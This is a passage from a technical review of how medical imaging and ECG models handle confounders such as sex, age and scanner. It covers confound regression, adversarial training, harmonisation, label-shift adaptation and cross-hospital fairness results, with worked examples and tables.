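The original test set lacks the 95% skew of the training data, so it does not represent the source population. In CheXpert as a whole, sex is almost unrelated to both pleural effusion and pneumonia, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.00 according to Jabbour and colleagues. That probably explains why each method scored the same on the original test set as on one that Müller and Berens had balanced by sex. In a test set with the training skew, sex alone would give an AUROC of 0.95. A model that ignored sex and scored about 0.88 everywhere would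 do at least seven points worse there than a model that used it, so the benchmark leaves out the population in which invariance would probably reduce accuracy. The near-zero correlations also mean that the experimenters created the strong associations with sex in these studies. Finding out what happens with the associations that occur in practice requires tests at other hospitals, which are discussed below.

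Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, changed the images instead of the weights. Their nuisance variable was another abnormality on the same X-ray, such as an enlarged heart when the model should detect pneumonia. The RoentMod image editor adds a named finding to an X-ray and leaves most of the patient's anatomy unchanged. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. Adding a lung mass to normal X-rays with RoentMod also raised the predictions of Ark+, a large model trained on several collections, for every other finding tested.

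The team then trained a network on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones. They compared it with an existing network trained only on real NIH images. Each cell gives the existing network's AUROC, then the new network's.

| Finding | NIH (source) | PadChest, Spain | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.74, 0.80 | 0.67, 0.69 | 0.54, 0.57 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.77, 0.96 | 0.78, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.77 |
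| Pleural effusion | 0.89, 0.94 | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| Lung mass | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.58, 0.59 |

The new network did better at the source for every finding, and its gains at the other hospitals were mostly smaller. If it had only given up information valid at the source, one would expect the opposite pattern. It probably did better because the synthetic images also taught it something about the diseases. The image generator had learned from MIMIC, so the new network indirectly received information from a second hospital. The two networks also split the NIH data differently, and Cooke and colleagues warn that this probably inflated the existing network's source scores. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of removing shortcuts. More varied real data seems to have helped more with pneumonia, for which Ark+ scored 0.88 on PadChest without training on it.

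Editing images can also create a new association. RoentMod added one requested finding at a time, and the new network tended to underestimate the probability of a finding when another was present. For a patient with two diseases, this could lead to a missed diagnosis.

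## Brain scans: when the disease signal and the nuisance variable share features

The marginal penalty on unweighted chest X-rays discarded signal that a better method would have kept. Brain scans pose a harder problem because age, puberty, sex and head size affect the same tissue measurements as the condition the model should detect. *Study of the Influence of Age in 18F-FDG PET Images* compares a healthy person of 78 with an Alzheimer's patient of 58. On a PET scan, which shows how much glucose the brain uses, the two had almost the same average signal (0.618 and 0.614). Correcting for age raised the values to 0.874 and 0.855, which widened the difference slightly.

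This signal is a mixed feature, so a strictly invariant model has to exclude it, as the theorem in the section on causal graphs showed. Researchers usually try to subtract the part due to V and keep the rest, but the two parts are hard to tell apart. *GeoSAE* (2026), which labels the internal features of a brain-MRI model, reports that without age correction nearly every feature looks related to Alzheimer's disease.

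### One feature, worked by hand

Suppose a scan yields one measurement, the volume of tissue lost in some brain region:

X = aY + bV + noise

Y is 1 for patients and 0 for healthy people, and V is age. In this example, the disease destroys a = 10 ml of tissue, and ageing destroys b = 0.5 ml a year. Half the people are patients, with an average age of 70, and half are healthy, with an average age of 60. Within each group, the standard deviation is 10 years for age and 10 ml for the noise. On average, patients have therefore lost 15 ml more tissue than healthy people, 10 ml from the disease and 5 ml because they are older.

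The standard correction, *confound regression*, fits a straight line predicting X from V and keeps only what the line leaves unexplained. If the line is fitted to everyone, its slope is

b + a × Cov(Y,V)/Var(V) = 0.5 + 10 × 2.5/125 = 0.7 ml a year

The slope is too steep because older people in these data are more often sick, so it includes some of the disease's effect as well as the effect of age. Subtracting 0.7 ml a year removes 7 of the 15 ml and leaves 8, although the disease caused 10. In general, the correction removes a fraction ρ² of the disease's effect on the group difference, where ρ is the correlation between V and Y, and ρ² is 0.2 here.

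Among healthy people Y is always 0, so X = bV + noise and the fitted slope is b. Subtracting 0.5 ml per year of age from everyone's measurement leaves the full 10 ml disease effect. The table gives the resulting AUROCs, assuming that age and noise are normally distributed within each group.

| Score | Patients 10 years older (source) | Patients and healthy people equally old |
|---|---|---|
| X, uncorrected | 0.83 | 0.74 |
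| X, slope fitted to everyone | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| X, slope fitted to healthy people | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Correcting with the right slope lowers performance at the source by seven points, all from losing the information that age provided. The steeper slope lowers it by five more. It makes the score uncorrelated with age in the whole dataset, as marginal independence requires, but among people with the same diagnosis the score now falls by 0.2 ml for each year of age. This new dependence on age disadvantages older patients.

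In *Age Correction in Dementia*, Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011) estimated the linear effect of age at each point in the brain from healthy people, then removed it from the scans of 80 Alzheimer's patients and 79 controls. Accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.0%, and from 81.9% to 83.2% on average over 60 random splits of the data. The two groups had the same average age, so age alone did not help distinguish them. The correction helped by removing age-related variation that had masked the disease in younger patients and resembled it in older controls.

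The method assumes that ageing affects patients and healthy people in the same way, apart from the disease, and that the controls cover the patients' ages. It also needs each new patient's age. Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020) show in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* that correcting only the training data is not enough, because a new patient's uncorrected X still contains bV. They tested this on movement recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease. When the association between age and disease reversed, AUROC fell considerably less if they had also corrected the test data.

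### A network whose features do not predict the confounder

A deep network creates its features during training, so there is no fixed measurement to correct beforehand. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, use an adversary instead, which tries to predict V from the 4,096 features that the main network extracts from each scan. Training alternates between the two networks. The main network minimises, and the adversary maximises,

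prediction error + λ × corr²(V, V̂)

where V̂ is the adversary's guess. The team computes the second term only in a selected group, such as healthy controls. Patients are older, so an adversary trained on everyone would penalise signs of the disease. Among controls, a feature that predicts age can only reflect normal ageing. HIV also speeds up brain ageing, which is a further reason to leave patients out of this step. The procedure aims at conditional independence but enforces it only among controls, and relies on the result carrying over to patients.

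The team tested it on brain MRIs of 122 people with HIV and 223 controls, who were six years younger on average. They also predicted sex from the MRIs of 674 adolescents, where V was a pubertal development score that was higher in girls. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the two groups. In the matched subsets, V has the same distribution in both groups, so it no longer helps predict Y.

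| Task | Training | Whole cohort | Matched on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Standard | 71.6% | 68.4% |
| HIV | Adversary trained on controls | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| Sex | Standard | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| Sex | Adversary trained on boys | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Sex | Adversary trained on girls | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Sex | Adversary trained on everyone | 83.0% | 83.3% |

The HIV network gained about six points in the age-matched group, where it recognised 63% of the younger patients and the standard network recognised only 36%. Its 2.5-point gain in the whole cohort was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Ignoring age cannot raise the best accuracy attainable in the whole cohort, so if the gain is real, it probably comes from less overfitting in a small dataset.

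The adolescent results were closer to the expected trade-off, with a loss of 1.5 points overall and a gain of 1.2 in the matched group. Both differences are small for a cohort of this size. The choice of group used to train the adversary made more difference. Training it on everyone lowered performance by four points even in the matched group, where puberty could not have helped the standard network, so the adversary had removed real signs of sex. Training it on boys worked better than training it on girls, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to boys covering the full range of puberty scores, though in theory either group would have been suitable.

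In a third test, the network estimated bone age from 12,611 hand X-rays, with sex as V. The boys were older on average. Because a continuous Y has no control group, the team trained the adversary on a resampled set of boys and girls with matching ages between 75 and 175 months. The average error fell from 13.8 to 11.2 months. When the adversary was trained on all the children instead, the error stayed close to the standard network's.

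### Predicting sex without brain size

Men have larger brains on average, so a model can predict sex from a scan without detecting any difference in how the brain works. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (More, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2021) tested how well sex could be predicted after removing the effect of brain size. The study used scans of brain activity at rest from 377 adults and two sets of features: how closely activity agrees within each of 160 regions, and how strongly it correlates between regions. Without any correction, the AUROCs were 0.838 and 0.874, respectively.

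The team then regressed every feature on brain size and age, and performance dropped substantially. An earlier study they cite had found a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. In the team's own study, the size of the drop depended on when they did the regression. They estimated performance by cross-validation, repeatedly training a model on nine tenths of the people and testing it on the remaining tenth. *Whole-data regression* fits the correction once, to all 377 people, before cross-validation begins. *Within-fold regression* fits it only to the nine tenths used for training, then applies the same slopes to the remaining tenth.

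Whole-data regression lets information from the test people into the training data, which normally makes results look too good. Here it made them look worse, with balanced accuracy close to chance. More and colleagues suggest that this is because whole-data regression removes the confounder more aggressively. It may also be because the corrected features have exactly zero correlation with brain size in the full dataset. If they happen to rise with brain size in the training part, they must fall with it in the test part, and a model that learned the training pattern will make errors there.

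In a second sample of 54 adults from the same project, most models performed better than in cross-validation, and the within-fold estimates were closer to this actual performance. That supports within-fold regression, although the sample is small. In a third sample of 484 people, with a wider age range and a different scanner, models using regional features performed worse than in cross-validation, while those using connections between regions performed better. No single method of correcting the new data worked best for both types of feature.

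Both procedures fit the slopes to men and women together, so they also remove part of any sex difference unrelated to brain size. The fraction removed is ρ², the share of variation in brain size that sex explains. If sex explained 40% of that variation, the procedures would remove 40% of the unrelated sex difference. The drop in performance therefore doesn't measure how much of the original performance was due to brain size alone.

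Confound regression can also add information about V to the features. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, show this in an extreme case where V is the label itself. On a bank's customer data, regressing V out of the features raised a decision tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98. Suppose a feature takes only whole numbers and the correction subtracts 0.1 from everyone in one group and 0.2 from everyone in the other. The decimals now reveal the group, and a tree can split on them, though a linear model could hardly use them. To detect leakage, Hamdan and colleagues shuffle each feature between people before the correction, which destroys all real information. The correction still raised the AUROC from 0.48 to 0.99. This check can miss leakage that depends on how V and the feature vary together.

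Weaker confounders also caused leakage in some datasets. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) describe such leakage after they regressed out sex, age and education while trying to predict test scores from the speech of 231 healthy adults. An accuracy gain after confound regression may therefore mean that the model relies more on V than before.

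### Harmonising scanners

When V is the scanner, researchers call the correction *harmonisation*. The usual tool, ComBat, assumes that each scanner shifts every measurement and changes its spread. It estimates both effects, pulls each scanner's estimates towards their overall average, and then removes the effects from the data. Users can list variables, such as age and diagnosis, whose effects ComBat should preserve.

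Leaving a biological factor out of ComBat's model causes the same error as the steep slope in the worked example. *TRAECR*, a 2026 description of a tool for preparing PET data, warns that ComBat may remove part of the factor's effect if the factor is also unevenly spread across scanners. Including the diagnosis in ComBat's model solves this for training data, but not for a new patient, whose diagnosis the prediction model is supposed to determine.

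One solution is again to use healthy people. Researchers can isolate a scanner's effect by scanning the same volunteers at every site, but this is rarely possible for a rare disease. *Superpixel-ComBat multi-site harmonization of unpaired T1W MRI data in Huntington's disease* (2026) instead uses healthy controls of similar age and sex at each site, with data from 538 people and six scanners.

ComBat also needs roughly 16 to 32 people per scanner to produce stable estimates. *Nonlinear Lifespan Trajectories of Memory and Fluid Reasoning*, a 2025 study, did not use it because one task had 595 scans from Philips machines and only 11 from GE.

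Harmonisation often leaves some scanner information in the data. In *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement* (2026), a classifier identified the scanner site with a balanced accuracy of 0.92 before harmonisation and 0.61 after the most effective version. Such figures need to be compared with the accuracy of guessing. *Dual adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for joint batch-effects removal* (Cavinato, Massi and colleagues, 2023) used adversaries to remove hospital and scanner effects from measurements of lymphoma lesions. Accuracy in identifying the hospital fell from 86% to 63%, and ComBat produced a similar drop. One of the two hospitals supplied 63% of the lesions, so always naming that hospital would be equally accurate.

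### Confounding or biology?

Researchers disagree about what a model loses when its accuracy falls after such a correction. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* argues that a prediction driven by age can mislead readers into seeing a link between brain structure and the outcome. It can also be useless, since asking a patient's age is much cheaper than scanning their brain. On this view, the lost accuracy came from the confound. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a case where this is true by design, because the researchers generated the labels from sex and age. Controlling for both removed most of the model's predictive power.

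*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) replies that a diagnostic association is useful whether or not it is causal. The researchers trained models to predict who smoked among 90,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Regressing out age made every prediction worse, including those for people older or younger than the training sample. In a simulation, regressing out age erased the separation between sick and healthy people. This is strong evidence against regressing on age alone. But age also raised the risk of disease in the simulation, so some of the information removed would have helped prediction in any population. The experiments also don't test a correction estimated among healthy people.

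The most direct evidence that a correction removed only the shortcut is accuracy in people for whom V and Y are unrelated. The model should do at least as well there as it did before the correction, as the HIV network did. If it does worse, as when the adversary trained on all adolescents, it has lost signal from the condition itself. This test can miss over-correction. In the worked example, the two slopes give almost the same AUROC when patients and healthy people are equally old. Researchers should therefore also check whether the score still varies with V among people with the same diagnosis. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) provides a formal test for such confounding. Models trained on the brain connections of 1,865 people sometimes failed it even after standard corrections.

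Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, show how hard the dispute is to settle without such a comparison. Their method regresses a network's features on V and Y together and subtracts only the part due to V, which would recover the correct slope in the worked example. They predicted sex from 10,686 children's MRIs, again with puberty as V. A standard network scored 86.9%, theirs 85.1% and an earlier adversarial network from the same group 81.6%. They argue that higher accuracy may come from "cheating" with puberty. That could explain the standard network's 1.8-point lead, since its features were more related to puberty than theirs. But the adversarial network's features were also more related to puberty than theirs, in both boys and girls, so its further loss of 3.5 points is hard to attribute to removing confounding.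 The main comparison pools all the children. Measuring accuracy among boys and girls at the same stage of puberty would show how much of each loss came from removing real signal about sex.

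## Electrocardiograms and age: when the model should be given the variable

The corrections for brain scans all try to remove the effect of age from the measurement. Developers can instead give the model the patient's age as an input. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) argues for this when V helps cause both the disease and the measurement. Its main example is the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A high BMI can cause left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, and both the BMI and the thickening alter the ECG. Age also affects both the heart and the recording. Yet many published models receive only the ECG, even when age and BMI are on file.

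### Why the patient mix stops mattering

Suppose a new hospital has older patients, but the disease is as common as before at each age, and age and disease affect the ECG as they did before. The joint distribution of the three variables has three factors:

P(X, Y, V) = P(X | Y, V) × P(Y | V) × P(V)

Only the last factor, the age mix, differs between the hospitals. By Bayes' rule, the risk for a patient whose ECG and age we know is

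P(Y | X, V) = P(X | Y, V) P(Y | V) / Σ_y P(X | y, V) P(y | V)

P(V) has cancelled out, so this risk is the same at both hospitals. The risk given the ECG alone is an average over the ages the patient might have:

P(Y | X) = Σ_v P(Y | X, v) P(v | X)

The weights P(v | X) depend on how common each age is, so this risk generally changes with the patient mix. Blaas and colleagues state the two results as a proposition and extend it to several variables, provided that each causes both the disease and the measurement.

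In the earlier age example, half the patients were over 60. Among patients with a sign of the disease, the risk was 31% for younger patients and 63% for older ones, but a model without age predicted 50% for both. If 90% of patients are over 60, the overall risk among those with the sign rises to 61%, but that model still predicts 50%. A model that includes age still predicts the correct 31% or 63%.

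The change in age mix also raises the prevalence from 20% to 28%. Many methods for removing spurious associations, including Makar's, assume a fixed prevalence, so their guarantees don't apply here.

### Three simulated populations

Blaas and colleagues simulated patients with one measurement, X, and a variable, V, that is either 0 or 1. In their first scenario, 40% of source patients have V = 1, and X varies around the averages below with a standard deviation of 1.

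| Group | Share with the disease | Average X, healthy | Average X, sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 0 | 20% | −1 | 1 |
| V = 1 | 90% | 3 | −3 |

(The paper prints the 20% as the healthy share, which looks like a misprint. Its reported results for this scenario follow only if 20% are sick, and the same correction is needed in the second scenario.)

A high X suggests disease when V = 0 and health when V = 1, so a model that isn't given V can easily misclassify patients with a high X. Blaas and colleagues report that the model using only X did worse than guessing once more than 80% of patients had V = 1. The table gives accuracies calculated from the parameters.

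| Model | 40% with V = 1 (source) | 90% with V = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always naming the commoner disease status | 52% | 83% |
| X only, trained at the source | 78% | 79% |
| X only, retrained at the target | 78% | 92% |
| X and V, trained at the source | 93% | 99% |

The accuracy of the model using only X barely changes, even though the task has become much easier because the groups with V = 1 are far apart. At the target, this model is 20 points less accurate than the model with V. About 13 of those points are due to outdated training and would disappear with retraining. The other 7 are due to not knowing V. Makar's invariant method did better than the model using only X in some targets and worse in others, although Blaas and colleagues had picked the training settings that gave Makar's method its best accuracy across all the targets.

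In the second scenario, V hardly matters. The disease affects 15% of patients with V = 0 and 30% of those with V = 1, and it raises X in both groups. When the groups are the same size, the best model is right for about 84% of patients, whether or not it uses V. All the models stayed close to the best possible performance as the proportions of the two groups changed, and including V did no harm.

In the third scenario, the association between V and Y is spurious. The prevalence stays at 22%, but the share of patients in whom V agrees with Y changes, as with the two scanners. P(Y | V) therefore changes, and the proposition no longer applies. Blaas and colleagues found that neither model was robust and that either could do better, depending on the parameters and the target. The invariant method was slightly more robust than the model using only X. The accuracies below follow from the published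 parameters.

| Model | V agrees with Y in 20% (source) | V agrees with Y in 80% |
|---|---|---|
| X only | 83% | 89% |
| X and V | 94% | 81% |
| X and V, with the association relearned | 94% | 92% |

Adding V improves accuracy by 11 points at the source and lowers it by 8 at the target. The last row shows that V is still useful at the target, provided the model uses V's new relation to the disease.

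### The test on real ECGs

Blaas and colleagues tested the idea on patient data from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second ECGs from 18,885 people. They trained a neural network to detect four kinds of abnormality: conduction disturbances, myocardial infarction (heart attack), hypertrophy, and ST/T changes, which affect the part of the trace after each heartbeat's main spike. One version received only the ECG. The other also used the patient's age to set multipliers and offsets for the network's internal features, so that it could interpret the same waveform differently at different ages. Attaching age to the final layer instead had worked less well.

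The team then drew progressively older subsets of the test set, raising the share of recordings from people over 74 from 25%, as in the training data, to 90%. They averaged the results over 10,000 random subsets and 100 training runs.

To check that the change was of the kind their proposition covers, they divided the patients into four age bands and counted how often each abnormality occurred in each band. Within each band, the frequencies stayed roughly constant as the population aged, and the differences between bands remained clear. This was to be expected, because choosing patients by age alone changes the frequency of disease at each age only by chance. The count would be more informative at a real second hospital, where the outcome would be uncertain. It would require the ages and diagnoses of some patients there, but not their ECGs. Without such data, the developers would have to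 rely on medical knowledge that the risk at each age is the same in both places. Neither approach can establish that the disease looks the same on the two hospitals' ECGs.

Both networks were less accurate in the older populations for all four abnormalities, and their AUROC fell for all except conduction disturbances. Adding age as an input helped slightly with myocardial infarction and conduction disturbances, but not consistently across the four. Including age did not lower AUROC in either the original or the older populations.

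Some of the fall in accuracy is unrelated to ignoring age. Hypertrophy, for example, became more common, so the accuracy of a model that never diagnosed it would have fallen from 88% to 84%. Blaas and colleagues could not measure how much of the decline retraining would have prevented, because the training set contained too few older patients to train a separate network on.

### Why age added so little

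The network might already be able to infer the patient's age from the ECG, and if it could do so exactly, entering age separately would add nothing. The team tested this by predicting age from the ECG and could explain only 64% of its variance. Mbilinyi, Moller-Hansen and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Neural Architectures for Real-Time ECG Interpretation on Limited Hardware* that the middle half of the ages in PTB-XL spans 22 years. If the ages are roughly normally distributed, the typical error of such a prediction is about ten years. The network could therefore distinguish a patient of 40 from one of 80, which may provide much of the benefit of knowing age, but it could not recover age exactly.

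Blaas and colleagues suggest that the disease affects the ECG much more strongly than age affects the risk of disease. If an ECG multiplies the odds of disease by 50, a younger patient in the earlier example has an 85% risk and an older one 96%, and a doctor would flag both. Age changes the decision mainly when the ECG is ambiguous, as with the sign that multiplied the odds by only four. The proposition also concerns exact probabilities, not a trained network's estimates, so the network may have failed to learn how to use age because it was trained on a finite number of patients.

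The choice of measures probably matters too, because the proposition is about risks, which accuracy and AUROC don't test directly. In the age example, the model without age underestimated the risk of patients with the sign by 11 points but still ranked them above patients without it. A calibration test could have shown a benefit that these measures missed.

In a larger comparison, Mbilinyi and colleagues tested five networks with and without age and sex on PTB-XL and on ECG collections from China and the United States. Adding the two variables again brought mostly marginal gains. Each network was tested on the collection it had been trained on, so the comparison doesn't measure what the variables add when the patient mix changes.

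### Keeping V when its association changes

If the association is spurious, giving the model V isn't enough. Developers must also correct for its new relation to Y at each site.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, do this without any diagnoses from the target. They treat each combination of disease and V as a single label, so that with two scanners there are four: sick on A, sick on B, healthy on A and healthy on B. They assume that patients with the same combination produce the same kinds of images everywhere, so that only the frequencies of the four combinations change. It follows from Bayes' rule that

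P_target(Y, V | X) ∝ P_source(Y, V | X) × P_target(Y, V) / P_source(Y, V)

The sign ∝ means that the four results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The method, called test-time label-shift adaptation, has five steps:

1. Train a model on source patients to predict the probability of each combination from the image. The training treats all four as equally common, so that the model has less reason to rely on the shortcut.
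2. Convert the predictions back to the source frequencies and calibrate them on source patients who were not used for training.
3. Count how often each combination occurs at the source.
4. Estimate the frequencies at the target from images without diagnoses. Start with the source frequencies, use the formula to calculate every target patient's four probabilities, and average them over the patients. These averages are the new estimates. Repeat until they stop changing.
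5. Apply the formula once more with the final frequencies, and add a patient's probabilities for "sick on A" and "sick on B" to obtain the risk of disease.

The repeated estimation in step 4 is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Suppose the association in the two-scanner example has reversed at the target, from 90% to 10%. The algorithm starts at 90%, moves to 77%, 57%, 41% and 30%, and eventually converges to 10%. The adapted model then uses scanner A as evidence that a patient is healthy and classifies 90% of patients correctly, ten percentage points more than the invariant model.

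The adaptation method from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, described earlier, reaches the same 90%, but it requires the true sign and the scanner to be independent given the disease. Sun and colleagues' method doesn't require this, so it can also use mixed features, such as a shadow that looks fainter on one scanner, but the source data must record V for at least some patients.

### Results on X-rays and skin images

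Sun and colleagues tested the method on pleural effusion in CheXpert, with sex as V. Sex matched the disease in 95% of training patients, and they created 21 target populations ranging from complete agreement between the two to complete disagreement. They summarised each X-ray with a pre-trained network and fitted a simple classifier to the summaries. The summaries predicted sex (AUROC 0.97) better than effusion (0.86).

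The unrestricted model's AUROC fell steadily as the association between sex and disease moved away from its training value. The invariant models' AUROC stayed about the same. The adapted model roughly matched them when sex and disease were unrelated and did better as the association grew stronger in either direction. Networks trained directly on the images showed the same pattern but performed worse overall.

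The theory predicts this result, but the test conditions were favourable. Every image came from CheXpert, so the images for each combination of sex and disease had the same distribution in every population. The team also constructed the extreme associations, as in the earlier CheXpert tests with sex.

The method becomes unwieldy when V is continuous, like age, or consists of several variables. *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a related approach that avoids estimating every combination. If images depend on the disease and V in the same way at every site, the ratio P(Y | X, V) / P(Y | V) can be used at all of them, up to rescaling. A network learns this ratio from the source data, and the developers multiply it by the new hospital's disease frequency at each value of V.

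In the age example, the older patient with the sign had a 63% risk when 30% of older patients were sick. If only 15% are sick at the new hospital, the same calculation gives 41%. If the frequency of disease at each age is unchanged, the correction has no effect, and the method is equivalent to giving the model V, as Blaas and colleagues recommend. The method therefore works for both causal and spurious associations, so developers don't need to know which they have. They do need to know V and Y for a set of patients at the new hospital, but they don't need images of those patients.

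Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, remove this requirement by estimating the frequencies with an EM algorithm. They also hide V at random during training so that the network can handle patients whose V is missing. They tested the method on naturally occurring differences between hospitals' data. One task was to recognise melanoma in about 70,000 skin images from ten sites, where its prevalence ranged from almost 0% to 40%, with age, sex and location on the body as V. In the other, a network trained to detect pneumonia in the NIH X-rays was tested on PadChest and on VinDr, a collection from Vietnam.

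The team measured performance with the F1-score, which combines the share of sick patients found with the share of positive results that are correct. The adapted model equalled or beat the other methods at the two melanoma test sites, and beat them at both pneumonia sites. It also generally did better than the 2023 version, even though that version had diagnoses from the target. The team left out Sun and colleagues' method because it can handle age only in bands.

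Most of this gain may have come from correcting for the overall prevalence of the disease rather than from using V. When the team withheld V at the test sites, the method could adjust only for prevalence, yet its scores were only slightly lower. A hospital can make that simpler correction to almost any model, as a later section discusses.

### When adaptation fails

These methods assume that disease and V affect the measurement in the same way at every hospital. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls it conditional shift when a disease looks different because of the population, the device or the protocol. The algorithm can't detect such a change and may treat it as a change in frequencies.

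Suppose the scanner in the two-scanner example still agrees with the disease in 90% of patients, but blurrier images make the shadow right in only 60% instead of 80%. The shadow and the scanner now agree less often, so the algorithm estimates that the scanner agrees with the disease in only 63% of patients. The adapted model starts to follow the shadow and is right 60% of the time. Without adaptation, it would have followed the scanner and been right 90% of the time.

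Adding variables to V makes the assumption more plausible, because they can account for more of the differences between images. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and some become too rare to learn. If a combination never occurs at the source, as in DeGrave's first dataset, the model cannot learn what it looks like.

Poor calibration is another source of error in the estimated frequencies, since they are averages of predicted probabilities. When Sun and colleagues skipped the calibration step on CheXpert, performance fell and varied more between runs. The adapted model also did much worse than a version given the true frequencies, which suggests that calibration mainly helps the algorithm estimate them.

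The target images must also represent the patients the model will serve, and there must be enough images. In an experiment with coloured digits, Sun and colleagues came closer to the performance possible with the true frequencies when they used 512 images instead of 64. Nguyen and colleagues do not establish how many images a real hospital would need.

Even with enough data, adaptation can do worse than unrestricted training. Sun and colleagues classified online comments as toxic or harmless, with V recording whether a comment concerned a minority group. When the most common combination of toxicity and V became even more common in the target data, the unrestricted model was 88% accurate and the adapted model 85%. The adapted model's accuracy fell to 80% when they hid V for about 94% of the training comments, although the same test on bird photographs made almost no difference.

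Unlabelled images may not reveal that two hospitals define a disease differently. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examines a case where one class of tumour could not occur under the target's labelling standard. None of the tested methods for estimating frequencies or detecting a mismatch revealed this, so the researchers had to get it from the data's documentation.

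## Demographic information in medical images: what happened at other hospitals

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the association between V and Y by mixing collections or leaving out patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used the data as the hospitals had collected them. They trained networks on data from one hospital and tested them on data from others, without controlling for differences between the hospitals. V was the patient's age, sex, race, or sex and race combined.

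The main training set was MIMIC, with 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. The outside test data were just under 500,000 images from CheXpert, the NIH, PadChest in Spain, VinDr in Vietnam and SIIM, another American collection. The networks had to detect an enlarged heart, a pleural effusion or a pneumothorax, or recognise an X-ray with no abnormality, labelled "no finding". The team compared standard training with five other methods: two that reweight patient groups, an adversary for marginal independence, an adversary for conditional independence, and a general method that averages a network's parameters over training. With different settings and random seeds, the team trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC alone. It also repeated the source tests on 32,259 skin images and 6,800 retinal photographs.

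A pneumothorax appeared in 3.4% of the images from MIMIC, 28.4% of those from SIIM and 0.3% of those from PadChest. Statistical tests also showed that the hospitals differed in the images themselves and in how often each demographic group had each disease.

### Encoded information and unequal errors

The team froze the trained network and fitted a logistic regression to its internal features to predict the patient's age group, sex or race. They used the regression's AUROC to measure how much demographic information the network had encoded.

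They measured harm separately, as the difference between two groups in how often the network missed disease. For the three diseases, this rate was the share of patients with the disease whom the network missed. For "no finding", it was the share of ill patients whom the network called healthy. They compared patients over 80 with those under 40, women with men, Black patients with White patients, and Black women with White men.

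Unrestricted networks encoded all the attributes and had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups on X-rays. The age gap reached 43 points on retinal photographs, while the gaps on skin images were below 2 points. Networks that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between encoding and gap size was 0.82 for age with "no finding", 0.71 for race with effusion, and 0.59 for sex with pneumothorax. This is consistent with networks using demographic shortcuts but doesn't prove it, because a training setting that makes a network encode more about age could widen the gap in some other way.

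### A small loss at the source

For enlarged hearts, unrestricted networks had a gap of 20 points between the oldest and youngest patients. Reweighting by group and the adversary for marginal independence could close it with a similar AUROC. Yang and colleagues plot the trade-off for each task and give no single figure for the loss in AUROC, but they describe it as minimal on the skin and retinal images. When they later chose networks for use elsewhere, they considered only those with an AUROC within 5% of the best unrestricted network's, which means at least about 0.76 if that network scored 0.80. They set the 5% as a limit on the loss, not as an estimate of it.

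Given the data, we would expect a small loss. The team's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), lists how often each group in MIMIC had each finding. We can use these frequencies and the group sizes to calculate the AUROC of a model that predicts each finding from the attribute alone.

| Finding in MIMIC | Groups compared | Frequency | AUROC from the attribute alone |
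|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Men, women | 4.0%, 2.8% | 0.55 |
| Pleural effusion | White, Black | 24.0%, 13.4% | 0.58 |
| Enlarged heart | Over 80, under 40 | 22.9%, 6.8% | 0.61 |
| No finding | Under 40, over 80 | 64.0%, 23.3% | 0.64 |

(The figures for race and age use all four groups that the preprint lists, not just the two shown.)

In the CheXpert data that Makar and colleagues had skewed, sex alone gave an AUROC of 0.86. Ignoring an attribute that gives 0.55 would reduce a model's accuracy much less, but it would also improve accuracy at a new hospital less, because a weak association can cause few errors when it disappears.

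The networks with smaller gaps did worse on other measures. For "no finding", they had larger differences between groups in calibration error, with correlations between the two gaps of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. They also had lower F1-scores. The conflict with calibration is mathematical. If a disease is more common in one group, a score that has the same distribution among sick patients in both groups, and among healthy patients in both, generally can't also correspond to the same risk in both. The model in the two-scanner table at the start satisfied conditional independence, but 89% of the patients it flagged on scanner A were sick (40 of 45), compared with 47% on scanner B (8 of 17).

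### Accuracy carried over and fairness often did not

Networks with a higher AUROC on MIMIC also had a higher AUROC on the outside data, for every combination of task and attribute. In the constructed experiments, the model that did best at the source did worst at the target, but there was no sign of that reversal here. This doesn't rule out a small reversal among the best networks, because including some poorly trained networks will produce a high correlation anyway. Still, I would not expect a hospital to gain much diagnostic accuracy by removing demographic information from models like these. Any benefit would have to come from a more even distribution of errors.

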